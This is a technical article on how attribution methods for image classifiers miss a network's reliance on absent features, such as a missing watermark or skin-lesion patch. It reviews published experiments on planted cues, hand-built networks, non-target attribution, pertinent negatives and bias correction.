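Zhou and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods against known answers before using them in practice. The hospital's auditor could do this with the hospital's own X-rays. She would reassign the labels at random, add a mark to one class, and train a network with the same architecture as the real one. After confirming by insertion that the network uses the mark, she would compute maps for marked and unmarked images and score the two groups separately. A method that finds every visible mark and no missing ones would have an average success rate of 50%, which would not show that it fails on the unmarked half.

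The rehearsal should use the same baselines as the real audit. If she instead draws them from the planted dataset, where half the images carry the mark, she might get good results for missing marks that wouldn't hold in an audit whose baselines all come from the general hospital. Repeating the rehearsal with only unmarked baselines would reveal this problem.

If the method fails to highlight the planted mark's location on unmarked images, a dark corner in the real maps is no evidence that the real network ignores watermarks. A success is less conclusive because it may apply only to marks of that kind. SHAP averaged 82% for watermarks but 47% for blurs, so she should try several marks with different shapes, sizes and positions. Zhou and colleagues caution that planted changes are artificial and that the failures may be less severe on natural data.

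## Tests on small networks whose workings are known

Tests with planted cues rely on the network learning the whole cue, but it may learn only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AttributionLab* with a network trained on two images, one per class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both correctly. When Zhang and colleagues split each image in two, the network still recognised the objects at the edge but did no better than chance on those in the centre. An attribution map that gave no weight to the central objects would therefore have been correct, but it would have scored lower on a test that counted both objects in each image as the cue.

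Two training images are an extreme case, and more varied data might have forced the network to use both objects. But in general, many models can fit the same data equally well while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. For example, a network that recognises squares may use the whole shape, the straight sides or only the corners.

Newer tests still make this assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the Where's Waldo books, and treats the shape as the correct attribution. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so attribution there is fairly clearly an error. But the network may not use the whole shape, since one corner could be enough to identify a triangle.

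### What label reassignment guarantees

Zhang and colleagues include the bird test by Zhou and colleagues among the tests that don't guarantee the network uses the planted cue. This is only partly fair, because a network that is more than 95% accurate after random label reassignment must be using something inside the joint effective region.

Label reassignment doesn't show which part of the region the network uses. For example, a network could ignore everything in the "IMG" watermark except the G. That wouldn't distort the results, because a map highlighting only the G would still have 100% of its attribution inside the region. A test that required the map to highlight the whole watermark would wrongly penalize it.

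High accuracy shows that the network distinguishes marked images from unmarked ones. It doesn't show whether the network classifies unmarked images as negative because the missing mark raises the negative score or because negative is its default answer. In a small enough network, researchers can find out by reading the weights.

### A motion detector built by hand

Hesse and colleagues deliberately built a network whose output depends on an absence. They took the idea from the fruit fly, which has neurons that respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. These neurons help the fly distinguish something moving right from an approaching predator, which looms larger and so produces motion in several directions at once. The Hassenstein–Reichardt model describes the neurons' response as rightward motion minus leftward motion.

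The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and has one channel for rightward motion (R) and one for leftward motion (L). The second layer combines them into two outputs:

- first output = R − L
- second output = 0.5R + 0.5L

The table gives simplified values in which each channel is 1 when it detects motion and 0 otherwise.

| Video | R | L | First output | Second output |
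|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward motion only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Motion in both directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first output encodes the absence of leftward motion, and its positive score comes from rightward motion. Hesse and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros to the video with only rightward motion. The map for the first output highlighted only that motion, so it showed where the score came from but not that leftward motion would have cancelled it.

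For this video, the two outputs' maps differ only in strength. The network has no biases, so if the leftward channel is off for the full video, it is also off for every dimmed copy on the path from black. Only R then contributes to the gradients, with a weight of 1 for the first output and 0.5 for the second. If a program scales both maps to the same maximum brightness, they look identical, even though leftward motion lowers one output and raises the other.

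Hesse and colleagues also searched for the image patches that activate each output most, a common way to find out what a neuron responds to. For the first output, these patches again showed only rightward motion, because an input that maximises R − L contains no leftward motion.

### A network trained to find a green pixel

The motion detector shows that a network can encode an absence, but not that training leads a network to do so. Hesse and colleagues therefore trained a network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. They generated 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The number of other coloured pixels varied in the same way in both classes, so the network could not use it to tell them apart.

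The network has two layers with two channels each and no biases. It processes every pixel separately and averages the results over the image. Such a small network doesn't always train successfully, so Hesse and colleagues trained five and used the best one.

In this network, one channel in the first layer reacts to red and blue, and the other reacts to green. The "no green pixel" output has a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel. On images without a green pixel, this output averaged 0.22, and inserting a green pixel lowered it to −0.11.

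On average, each of the roughly ten other coloured pixels in an image adds about 0.022 to the output, while a green pixel subtracts 0.33, as much as 15 of the other pixels add. The output therefore usually stays negative even with 12 others, since 12 × 0.022 − 0.33 ≈ −0.07.

For an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros highlighted only the other coloured pixels. Someone reading this map would think the network recognises the class by its red and blue pixels, although the other class has just as many. The network needs them only to produce a positive score, because without biases it gives an entirely black image a score of 0, even though that image has no green pixel either.

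Other methods would also work poorly on this network. At a black pixel, the sum entering each ReLU is exactly 0, and common software sets the ReLU's gradient to 0 there, so a plain gradient map would be dark wherever a green pixel could have appeared.

Expected gradients, with the whole dataset as baselines, would even give these places the wrong sign. A given position contains a green pixel in 0.5 out of 1,024 baselines on average, and another coloured pixel in about 10 out of 1,024. An empty position in the input then gets

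−(0.5 × (−0.33) + 10 × 0.022) / 1,024 ≈ −0.00005

The missing green pixel adds a little credit, but the missing red and blue pixels take away slightly more. Both effects are tiny compared with the 0.022 for a visible coloured pixel.

### What swapping the pixel leaves open

In 2019, Yash Goyal and other researchers proposed the counterfactual method that picked out the green pixel. It compares an image from each class and looks for patches that change the prediction when swapped.

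The same explanation can fit several kinds of network. Suppose an image with a green pixel scores 1 for "green" and 0 for "no green". Swapping the pixel out could change the two scores to −1 and 0 if the network used the pixel only as evidence for "green", to 1 and 2 if the pixel only suppressed the "no green" score, or to 0 and 1 if it did both. The prediction flips each time, and the explanation is the same. In this network, the learned weights are roughly mirrored between the outputs, so it is an example of the third case.

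Swaps between photographs are harder to interpret, because replacing a spaniel's snout with a setter's both removes evidence against "setter" and adds evidence for it.

### Counting colours on a known background

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand too, so they knew which pixels the network uses and could check attribution methods against the correct answer. Among other things, they tested how the choice of baseline affects the attribution map. Their images have a dark grey background, with red, green and blue values of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each image contains four patches in different colours, and a random half of the pixels in each patch keep the background colour. The network has to identify the colour with the most pixels.

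It has a detector for each colour. For the orange (255, 127, 0), the detector computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I₂₅₅(r) + I₁₂₇(g) + I₀(b) − 2)

where I₂₅₅(r) is 1 if r is 255 and 0 if it is any other whole number, and likewise for the other two. The detector outputs 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and the counts become the raw scores. A correct map therefore gives positive attribution to the winning colour, negative attribution to the other three, and none to the background.

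Trained networks often respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any colour other than the background and the colours the network counts. These channels feed into the counting layers through random weights. Black is one of these unfamiliar colours, even though it looks almost the same as the background.

They scored each map by its precision (the share of attribution on relevant pixels) and its recall (the average strength of attribution on those pixels, with the strongest scaled to 1). The two combine into an F₁ score:

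F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method needed a score of at least 0.5 to pass. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). Occlusion also failed with black and passed with the background colour.

With the black baseline, every background pixel changes colour along the path, and the network reacts to the unfamiliar colours. Integrated gradients then gave the background random positive and negative attribution. Even weak attribution can greatly reduce precision when it is spread over many pixels. Suppose 5% of the pixels are relevant and each get an attribution of 1, while the other 95% each get 0.2. Precision is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%, and F₁ is only 0.34 despite perfect recall.

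With the true baseline, the background pixels never change, so their attribution is exactly zero. All the attribution falls on the coloured pixels, so precision is 100% however the network uses them. The improvement in precision therefore follows from the formula and doesn't show that the method gives each coloured pixel the right sign or amount.

A second task supports the conclusion that the baseline caused the failure. The network counted white pixels on a black background and output the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black was the correct baseline here, and integrated gradients had nearly the best possible precision and recall.

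Among the other methods, DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. That would be a serious problem for detecting suppression, because a visible mark that lowers a score should get negative attribution. Whether LIME passed depended on how a separate program divided the image into regions. Grad-CAM passed a test of positive evidence only, since it can't show negative evidence.

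Zhang and colleagues also computed maps for VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. Maps made with different baselines highlighted different foreground objects, but nobody can say which map was right because the correct answer isn't known.

### Unfamiliar colours in the scoring

Zhang and colleagues also used the colour counter to measure how much unfamiliar colours distort ablation tests and similar comparisons of attribution methods. The insertion test starts with a black canvas, adds the image's pixels in order of attribution, and records the probability of the correct class. The deletion test instead blacks out pixels in order of attribution. Sensitivity-N blacks out random sets of pixels and checks whether their total attribution matches the change in the output.

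Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with each test and compared the rankings with those based on the known answers. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Test | Without the reaction to unfamiliar colours | With the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

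With the reaction switched on, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. The exact figures are doubtful, because the insertion rankings that Zhang and colleagues list give correlations of about 0.76 and −0.36 instead. They also based the correct ranking on all relevant pixels in one case and only on the winning colour in the other. But agreement falls for all three tests with either set of figures. In the task with white pixels, where black was the background colour, insertion's agreement with the known answers was 0.94.

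### A wrong baseline and a real absence

The colour counter tests a different problem from the other two networks. Black was the wrong baseline for the colour counter, and using the background colour corrected the map. In the green-pixel network, black is the colour that the network ignores, since both channels in its first layer output 0 for it. Black is therefore the true baseline in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but the map still misses the green pixel.

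| Network | Colour the network ignores | Baseline | What integrated gradients highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detector | black | black | rightward motion |
| Green pixel | black | black | the other coloured pixels |
| Colour counter | dark grey | black | coloured pixels and background |
| Colour counter | dark grey | dark grey | coloured pixels |

A neutral baseline prevents false credit to an empty background, but it also ensures that an object missing from that background gets none.

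The colour counter also relies on absence, although its answer key doesn't include this. Suppose the winning colour has 100 pixels, the runner-up has 99, and the others have far fewer. The winner's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Painting one background pixel in the runner-up's colour creates a tie and lowers the winner's probability to 50%. The prediction therefore depends on the absence of that extra pixel, but a map that highlighted the background would score worse.

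*XAI-Units* (2025), a later collection of tests on networks with known weights, makes this choice explicit. In several of its tests, a feature's correct attribution is the network's output minus the output with that feature set to 0. In one network, some features can cancel the contribution of others. Suppose a feature contributes 2 unless a cancelling feature is 1. When the cancelling feature is 1, its correct attribution is 0 − 2 = −2. When it is 0, its correct attribution is 2 − 2 = 0, even though the output is 2 only because nothing was cancelled. A method that credited the missing cancellation would be wrong by this definition. Researchers who know the weights can work out how the network responds to any change, but they still have to decide which change the attribution should explain.

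### From small networks to large ones

The green-pixel network learned to encode an absence, but its design made this more likely. It had no biases, so it could give a positive score to "no green pixel" only by using the other coloured pixels. Neither this network nor the motion detector shows how often large models rely on absences, so the experiments with patches pasted into ImageNet photographs are more relevant to that question.

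Small networks also make reliance on absences unusually easy to find. Each channel in the green-pixel network has one clear role, so the signs of a few weights explain the output. In a large network, a watermark detector may be spread over many neurons and layers.

Inserting the missing object is also easier in simple images. In the green-pixel network, Hesse and colleagues got the same score, −0.11, whether they added a green pixel as in the training data or pasted in a suppressive patch from another image. They repeated the comparison on a network trained on skin images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. Its "malignant" score fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added a coloured patch as in the training data, but to −0.98 when they pasted in suppressive patches from other images. So in realistic images, the size of the effect depends on how a researcher inserts the object.

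The colour counter is artificial in a different way, because its detector switches on only in the last 0.3% of the path from the background colour to orange. A trained network would usually respond more gradually. Zhang and colleagues also chose how the counter reacts to unfamiliar colours, so the drop to 0.02 shows that the insertion test can break down, but not how badly it would for a particular trained model. They acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they didn't test transformers.

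Integrated gradients assigns zero credit to any input that exactly matches the baseline. This follows from the method's formula, so it also happens in large networks, but it is rarer in photographs, where few pixels match the baseline exactly.

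## Methods that reveal the missing evidence

An attribution map of an unmarked X-ray can't easily show that the network relies on the watermark, because the watermark isn't in the image. One remedy is to explain the "healthy" score on images that have the watermark, even though the network classifies them as ill. Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution. Other methods search for whatever lowers a score, or add the watermark to an image and measure how the score changes.

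### Explaining "healthy" on ill patients' X-rays

People usually compute an attribution map for the class that the network predicted, so for a marked X-ray they explain the "ill" score. Non-target attribution has four steps:

1. Choose the class to investigate, such as "healthy".
2. Take images from other classes, such as X-rays of ill patients.
3. Compute the attribution for the "healthy" score on each image, keeping the signs.
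4. Look for regions that get negative attribution in many images, and check what they contain.

As shown earlier for s = b − m, a black baseline gives a visible mark a credit of −1, because the mark is in the input but not in the baseline. The nine-pixel mark and a mark with a dark gap also get −1. The method fails if the baseline also contains the mark, as it would if the auditor used only X-rays from the specialist centre as baselines.

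The table shows what this adds to an ordinary map for the suppression and default networks from the first section. It gives the credit assigned to the watermark on a marked X-ray, assuming the baseline has no watermark and the watermark's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

| Network | Credit for the "healthy" score | Credit for the "ill" score |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | −3 | 0 |
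| Default | 0 | 3 |

An auditor who explains only the predicted class could miss the suppression network's reliance on the watermark in every image. On unmarked X-rays, the black baseline gives the corner no credit. On marked X-rays, the predicted class is "ill", and the watermark doesn't affect that score. Only the map for "healthy", the non-target class, shows the watermark's effect. The auditor should explain raw scores, because probabilities don't distinguish the two networks. If a network combined both mechanisms, the "ill" and "healthy" maps would both highlight the watermark.

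Hesse and colleagues tested the method on the motion detector and the green-pixel network. For the video with motion in both directions, the map for the first output assigned negative attribution to the leftward motion. For an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green pixel" assigned negative attribution to that pixel. In both cases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline showed the suppression that it had missed when applied to the other class.

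More surprisingly, the map for the "green pixel" output gave the red and blue pixels negative attribution, although they are equally common in both classes. A feature that lowers a score can therefore correctly receive negative attribution even if it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

Hesse and colleagues point out that some adversarial attacks also compute gradients for a class that the image doesn't belong to. Their new contribution is to interpret the negative regions as content whose absence the network uses as evidence. This interpretation assumes that whatever replaces the mark in an unmarked image has little effect on the score.

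### Noise and cost

Negative attribution is common even when nothing relevant is present. Hesse and colleagues measured it for the "malignant" score of a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to rely on coloured patches. On malignant images, the average negative attribution was 926.55 without a patch and 1,469.09 after they added one, so about 63% of the final amount was there before the patch.

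An auditor should therefore look for regions that receive negative credit in many images. Suppose the watermark's true credit is −1 and random noise in the corner has a standard deviation of 3. She can hardly distinguish the watermark's effect from noise in a single map, but the average over 100 maps has a standard error of 0.3. If the watermark's position varies between images, she can't average by position and would have to cut out the negative regions and look for something they have in common.

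Producing all these maps can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes and one image of each, an ordinary analysis requires 1,000 maps, while explaining every other class on every image requires 999,000 more. For each channel near the end of ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues instead found the ten ImageNet patches that activated it least and computed attributions only on the images containing them. The average negative attribution was 178.25, compared with 112.44 for ten random images. Some difference was likely, since they had chosen images containing something that lowers the channel's activation. But the result suggests that a small, well-chosen set of images can replace an exhaustive search.

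The auditor doesn't have to know what the mark is, but she does need images that contain it.

### When the other class lacks the right context

Images from another class may also lack the positive potential that the mark suppresses. Suppose part of the "healthy" score comes from a neuron that outputs

max(0, 2h − 3m)

where h is 1 if the lungs look clear and 0 if they don't, and m is 1 if there is a watermark. An unmarked X-ray with clear lungs activates the neuron at 2, and adding the watermark reduces this to 0. But the neuron is off for an ill patient's X-ray whether or not there is a watermark, so a non-target map gives the watermark no credit.

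Pasting the watermark into the healthy X-ray may not solve the problem if the auditor then uses integrated gradients with a black baseline. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features grow together, so the neuron's sum is 2α − 3α = −α. Because this sum is never positive, the neuron stays off and both features get zero attribution. The table compares this with other calculations.

| Image | Baseline | Method | Credit to the watermark |
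|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, marked | black | integrated gradients | 0 |
| Healthy, watermark added | black | integrated gradients | 0 |
| Healthy, watermark added | black | Baseline Shapley | −1 |
| Healthy, watermark added | the same X-ray, unmarked | integrated gradients | −2 |

Baseline Shapley gives the watermark some credit because one of its two orders adds the clear lungs first, which turns the neuron on, and then the watermark, which turns it off. The last row gives the full effect, which the auditor could also get by comparing the outputs for the two X-rays.

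### Minimising a neuron's activation

As the motion detector showed, the inputs that activate a neuron most leave out whatever suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues therefore propose also searching for the input x̂ that minimises the activation zⱼ of neuron j:

x̂ = arg minₓ zⱼ(x)

They measure zⱼ before the activation function, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. The neuron described earlier, which computes "lungs and no watermark", has a weight of 2 from the lung detector and −3 from the watermark detector. Its sum is 0 for an empty image, −1 for a watermarked X-ray, and −3, the lowest value, for a watermark on an empty image. After the ReLU, all three become 0, so searching on the output can't distinguish a watermark from an empty image.

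In the motion detector, the patch with the lowest activation for the first output showed leftward motion. For the second output, which adds the two directions, the lowest activation was 0, so nothing in the data suppressed it. In the green-pixel network, the search on the "no green pixel" output found the green pixel.

Researchers can search a dataset, as Hesse and colleagues did, or generate an image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to generate one by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels, and mentions that this can also produce a very negative example. Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that doesn't occur in real images. A generator trained on real images makes the result more realistic, but then it may be unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which the generator. A dataset search avoids this problem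 but can find only marks that the dataset contains.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) object to minimisation for two reasons. First, a ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so training doesn't reward making the sum extremely negative. Second, the minimising images often make little sense to people. In the first layer of InceptionV1, they looked like the maximising images with the colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one from the other. In later layers, the pairs seemed arbitrary and people couldn't learn to match them.

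One suggested method is to study images that excite and suppress a neuron at the same time. In a watermarked X-ray, for example, the lungs contribute +2 to the lung neuron and the watermark contributes −3, so the neuron's output is 0. Without the negative weight, the output would be 2. A watermark on an empty image minimises the sum of these contributions, but the output is 0 with or without the negative weight.

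The objection is a good one, but the patch experiment on ImageNet networks partly answers it, because its altered images combined strong excitation with suppression, roughly as Hamblin and colleagues recommend. They also warn that their method may fail for a network that stores more features than it has neurons. Such a network may use negative weights just to cancel interference between unrelated features, and an image with strong excitation and suppression may then contain nothing relevant to the neuron.

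Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a similar search on models of monkey neurons. In *Letting the neural code speak*, they trained networks to predict how neurons in two visual areas, V1 and V4, respond to images. For each neuron, they picked the 15 images out of 1.2 million with the lowest predicted response. A language model then summarised what those images had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. The generated pictures pushed the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the V4 neurons but only 56% of the V1 neurons, perhaps because simple patterns are harder to describe in words.

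An auditor could use the same approach to turn suppressing patches into a testable hypothesis, such as "white letters in a corner". A low response to new pictures of the described object would be ambiguous, because those pictures may only lack whatever excites the neuron. Adding the object to an image that excites the neuron would test whether the object suppresses the response.

### Pertinent negatives

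Non-target attribution needs an image that contains the mark, but pertinent negatives can be found from an image that lacks it. They are the features that must stay absent for the prediction to remain the same. The term comes from medicine. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, who could have either flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

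Their method searches for a small addition δ to the image x that changes the predicted class, by minimising

c × f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term, f(δ), is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, with a lower limit so that the search doesn't push the gap further than necessary. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct real images, so the last term penalises additions that make the image unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the terms' relative weights. The addition can brighten pixels but not darken them.

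On handwritten digits, the method found that a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 would turn it into a 5. The explanation for "3" therefore includes the absence of that line.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained the predictions of a network that rated the risk of company invoices. It rated one invoice low risk partly because the supplier wasn't in a high-risk country, and an expert agreed that a supplier in such a country would have raised the risk. As with the film reviews, the missing feature has its own entry in the table, so it is easy to identify. The researchers report that the additions changed the prediction every time, but this isn't independent evidence for the method, because the search selects additions that change the prediction.

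Finding a watermark this way is much harder. With the nine-pixel detector, brightening one pixel in a black corner has no effect on the score, so the gradient doesn't guide the search toward a watermark. A real detector may respond a little to part of a watermark, which would help. But the search might also find an unrelated pattern that fools the network.

The method also treats black as absence, which suits white digits on black but not most photographs. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "no signal". Most of the same researchers later explained, in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen et al., 2019), that changing pixel values is a poor definition of addition because brightening an object that is darker than its background can make it vanish. The method still counts this as adding something.

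Luss and colleagues therefore define addition in terms of recognisable attributes, such as glasses or a smile. The search can strengthen attributes, with a penalty for weakening any, and an image generator keeps the result realistic. They applied the method to faces, clothes and skin lesions, using factors the generator had learned for the lesions because they had no labelled attributes. The method could reveal a missing watermark only if one of the attributes or factors represents it, so the problem becomes choosing which ones to include.

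*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that changes the prediction. Like swapping the green pixel, finding a pertinent negative therefore can't distinguish the suppression network from the default network.

### Adding the mark to matched images

Once an auditor has found a candidate mark with any of these methods, she can run the insertion test described earlier. Nauta and colleagues' original skin-lesion classifier detected 88.6% of the malignant lesions in the test, but only 19.1% after they added a patch to each image. Filling the same area with computer-generated skin didn't cause similar drops, so the patch itself caused the drop, not what it covered.

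Nauta and colleagues also trained a new classifier after replacing every patch in the training images with generated skin. Adding patches still reduced this classifier's detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suggest that it may have reacted unpredictably to the unfamiliar patches. A drop after insertion therefore shows that the patch changes the diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut from its training data.

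Image-editing models offer a more realistic alternative to pasted patches. *LINE* (2026), which uses language models to label neurons, tested its labels by having an image-editing model remove one object from a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. To test for an encoded absence, a researcher would instead use the editing model to add an object, and would still need a control edit because the editing model might also change other details.

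### Correcting a skin-lesion classifier

If non-target attribution identifies reliance on an absence, penalising that attribution during training should reduce the reliance. Hesse and colleagues tested this on ISIC images, using 1,168 for training and 524 for evaluation, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. They added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. They used a version of ResNet-50 designed for training with penalties on its attributions.

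They compared two penalties. Let a(benign) be the average size of the attribution per patch pixel for the "benign" score, and a(malignant) the same for the "malignant" score. The training losses were

- presence only: classification loss + 2λ × a(benign)
- presence and absence: classification loss + λ × (a(benign) + a(malignant))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the patches are on benign images, so a(malignant) is a non-target attribution. The factor of 2 in the first loss gives both penalties the same total weight.

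Under the first penalty, a network can stop using the patch to raise the "benign" score but still use it to lower the "malignant" score. The attribution for "benign" is then zero, but a missing patch still counts as evidence of cancer. The second penalty covers both scores.

The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs. In the last column, the patches are on the malignant images instead of the benign ones.

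| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence penalised | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence penalised | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Trained without patches | not given | 0.81 | not given |

Without correction, the network relied almost entirely on the patch. It misclassified nearly every image when the patches moved to the other class, and it classified almost every image without a patch as malignant. Penalising presence helped a lot, and adding the non-target penalty helped further. On images without patches, the fully corrected network was as accurate on average as one trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that their strategy "successfully removes the bias".

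### How much of the bias remains

The accuracies for each class make that conclusion look too strong.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Presence penalised | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence penalised | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Trained without patches | 0.84 | 0.77 | not given |

Adding a patch to the malignant images still reduced the fully corrected network's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43, so it missed more than half of the cancers that had a patch beside them. The drop was larger with the presence penalty alone, from 0.88 to 0.17.

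Both networks averaged 0.81, but the corrected one was worse than the one trained without patches on benign images (0.74 against 0.84) and better on malignant ones (0.88 against 0.77). It classified more unpatched lesions as malignant, as we would expect if a missing patch still counted as evidence of cancer. This evidence is weak because the results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.07.

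The attribution maps look better than the accuracies. With patches on the malignant images, the share of attribution inside the patch fell from 47% without correction to 13% with the presence penalty and 8% with both. But training directly reduced the attribution to the patch, so a low share is weak evidence that the network ignores it. The loss of 45 percentage points in accuracy measures this more directly.

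Some of that loss might occur even without a learned bias. Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier without patches, and it lost about 33 points when they added them. The two experiments used different networks and patches, so the comparison is rough. The corrected network had also seen a patch in every benign training image, so its errors are less likely to come from unfamiliarity with patches. Hesse and colleagues could have settled the question by testing their network trained without the bias on malignant images with added patches, but they don't report this result.

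They also chose λ to give the best performance on unbiased data. This favours the accuracies without patches, and a hospital whose images all have the bias couldn't choose λ this way. The method also needs the location of every patch in the training images. Replacing the patches with generated skin also requires this, but doesn't involve attribution.

The second penalty's benefit varied in two further experiments. When Hesse and colleagues applied the bias to only half of the training images, the penalty raised average accuracy with reversed patches from 0.46 to 0.64. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, it raised accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.60. As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication, so it is unclear how well the correction would work on other data or on naturally occurring marks.
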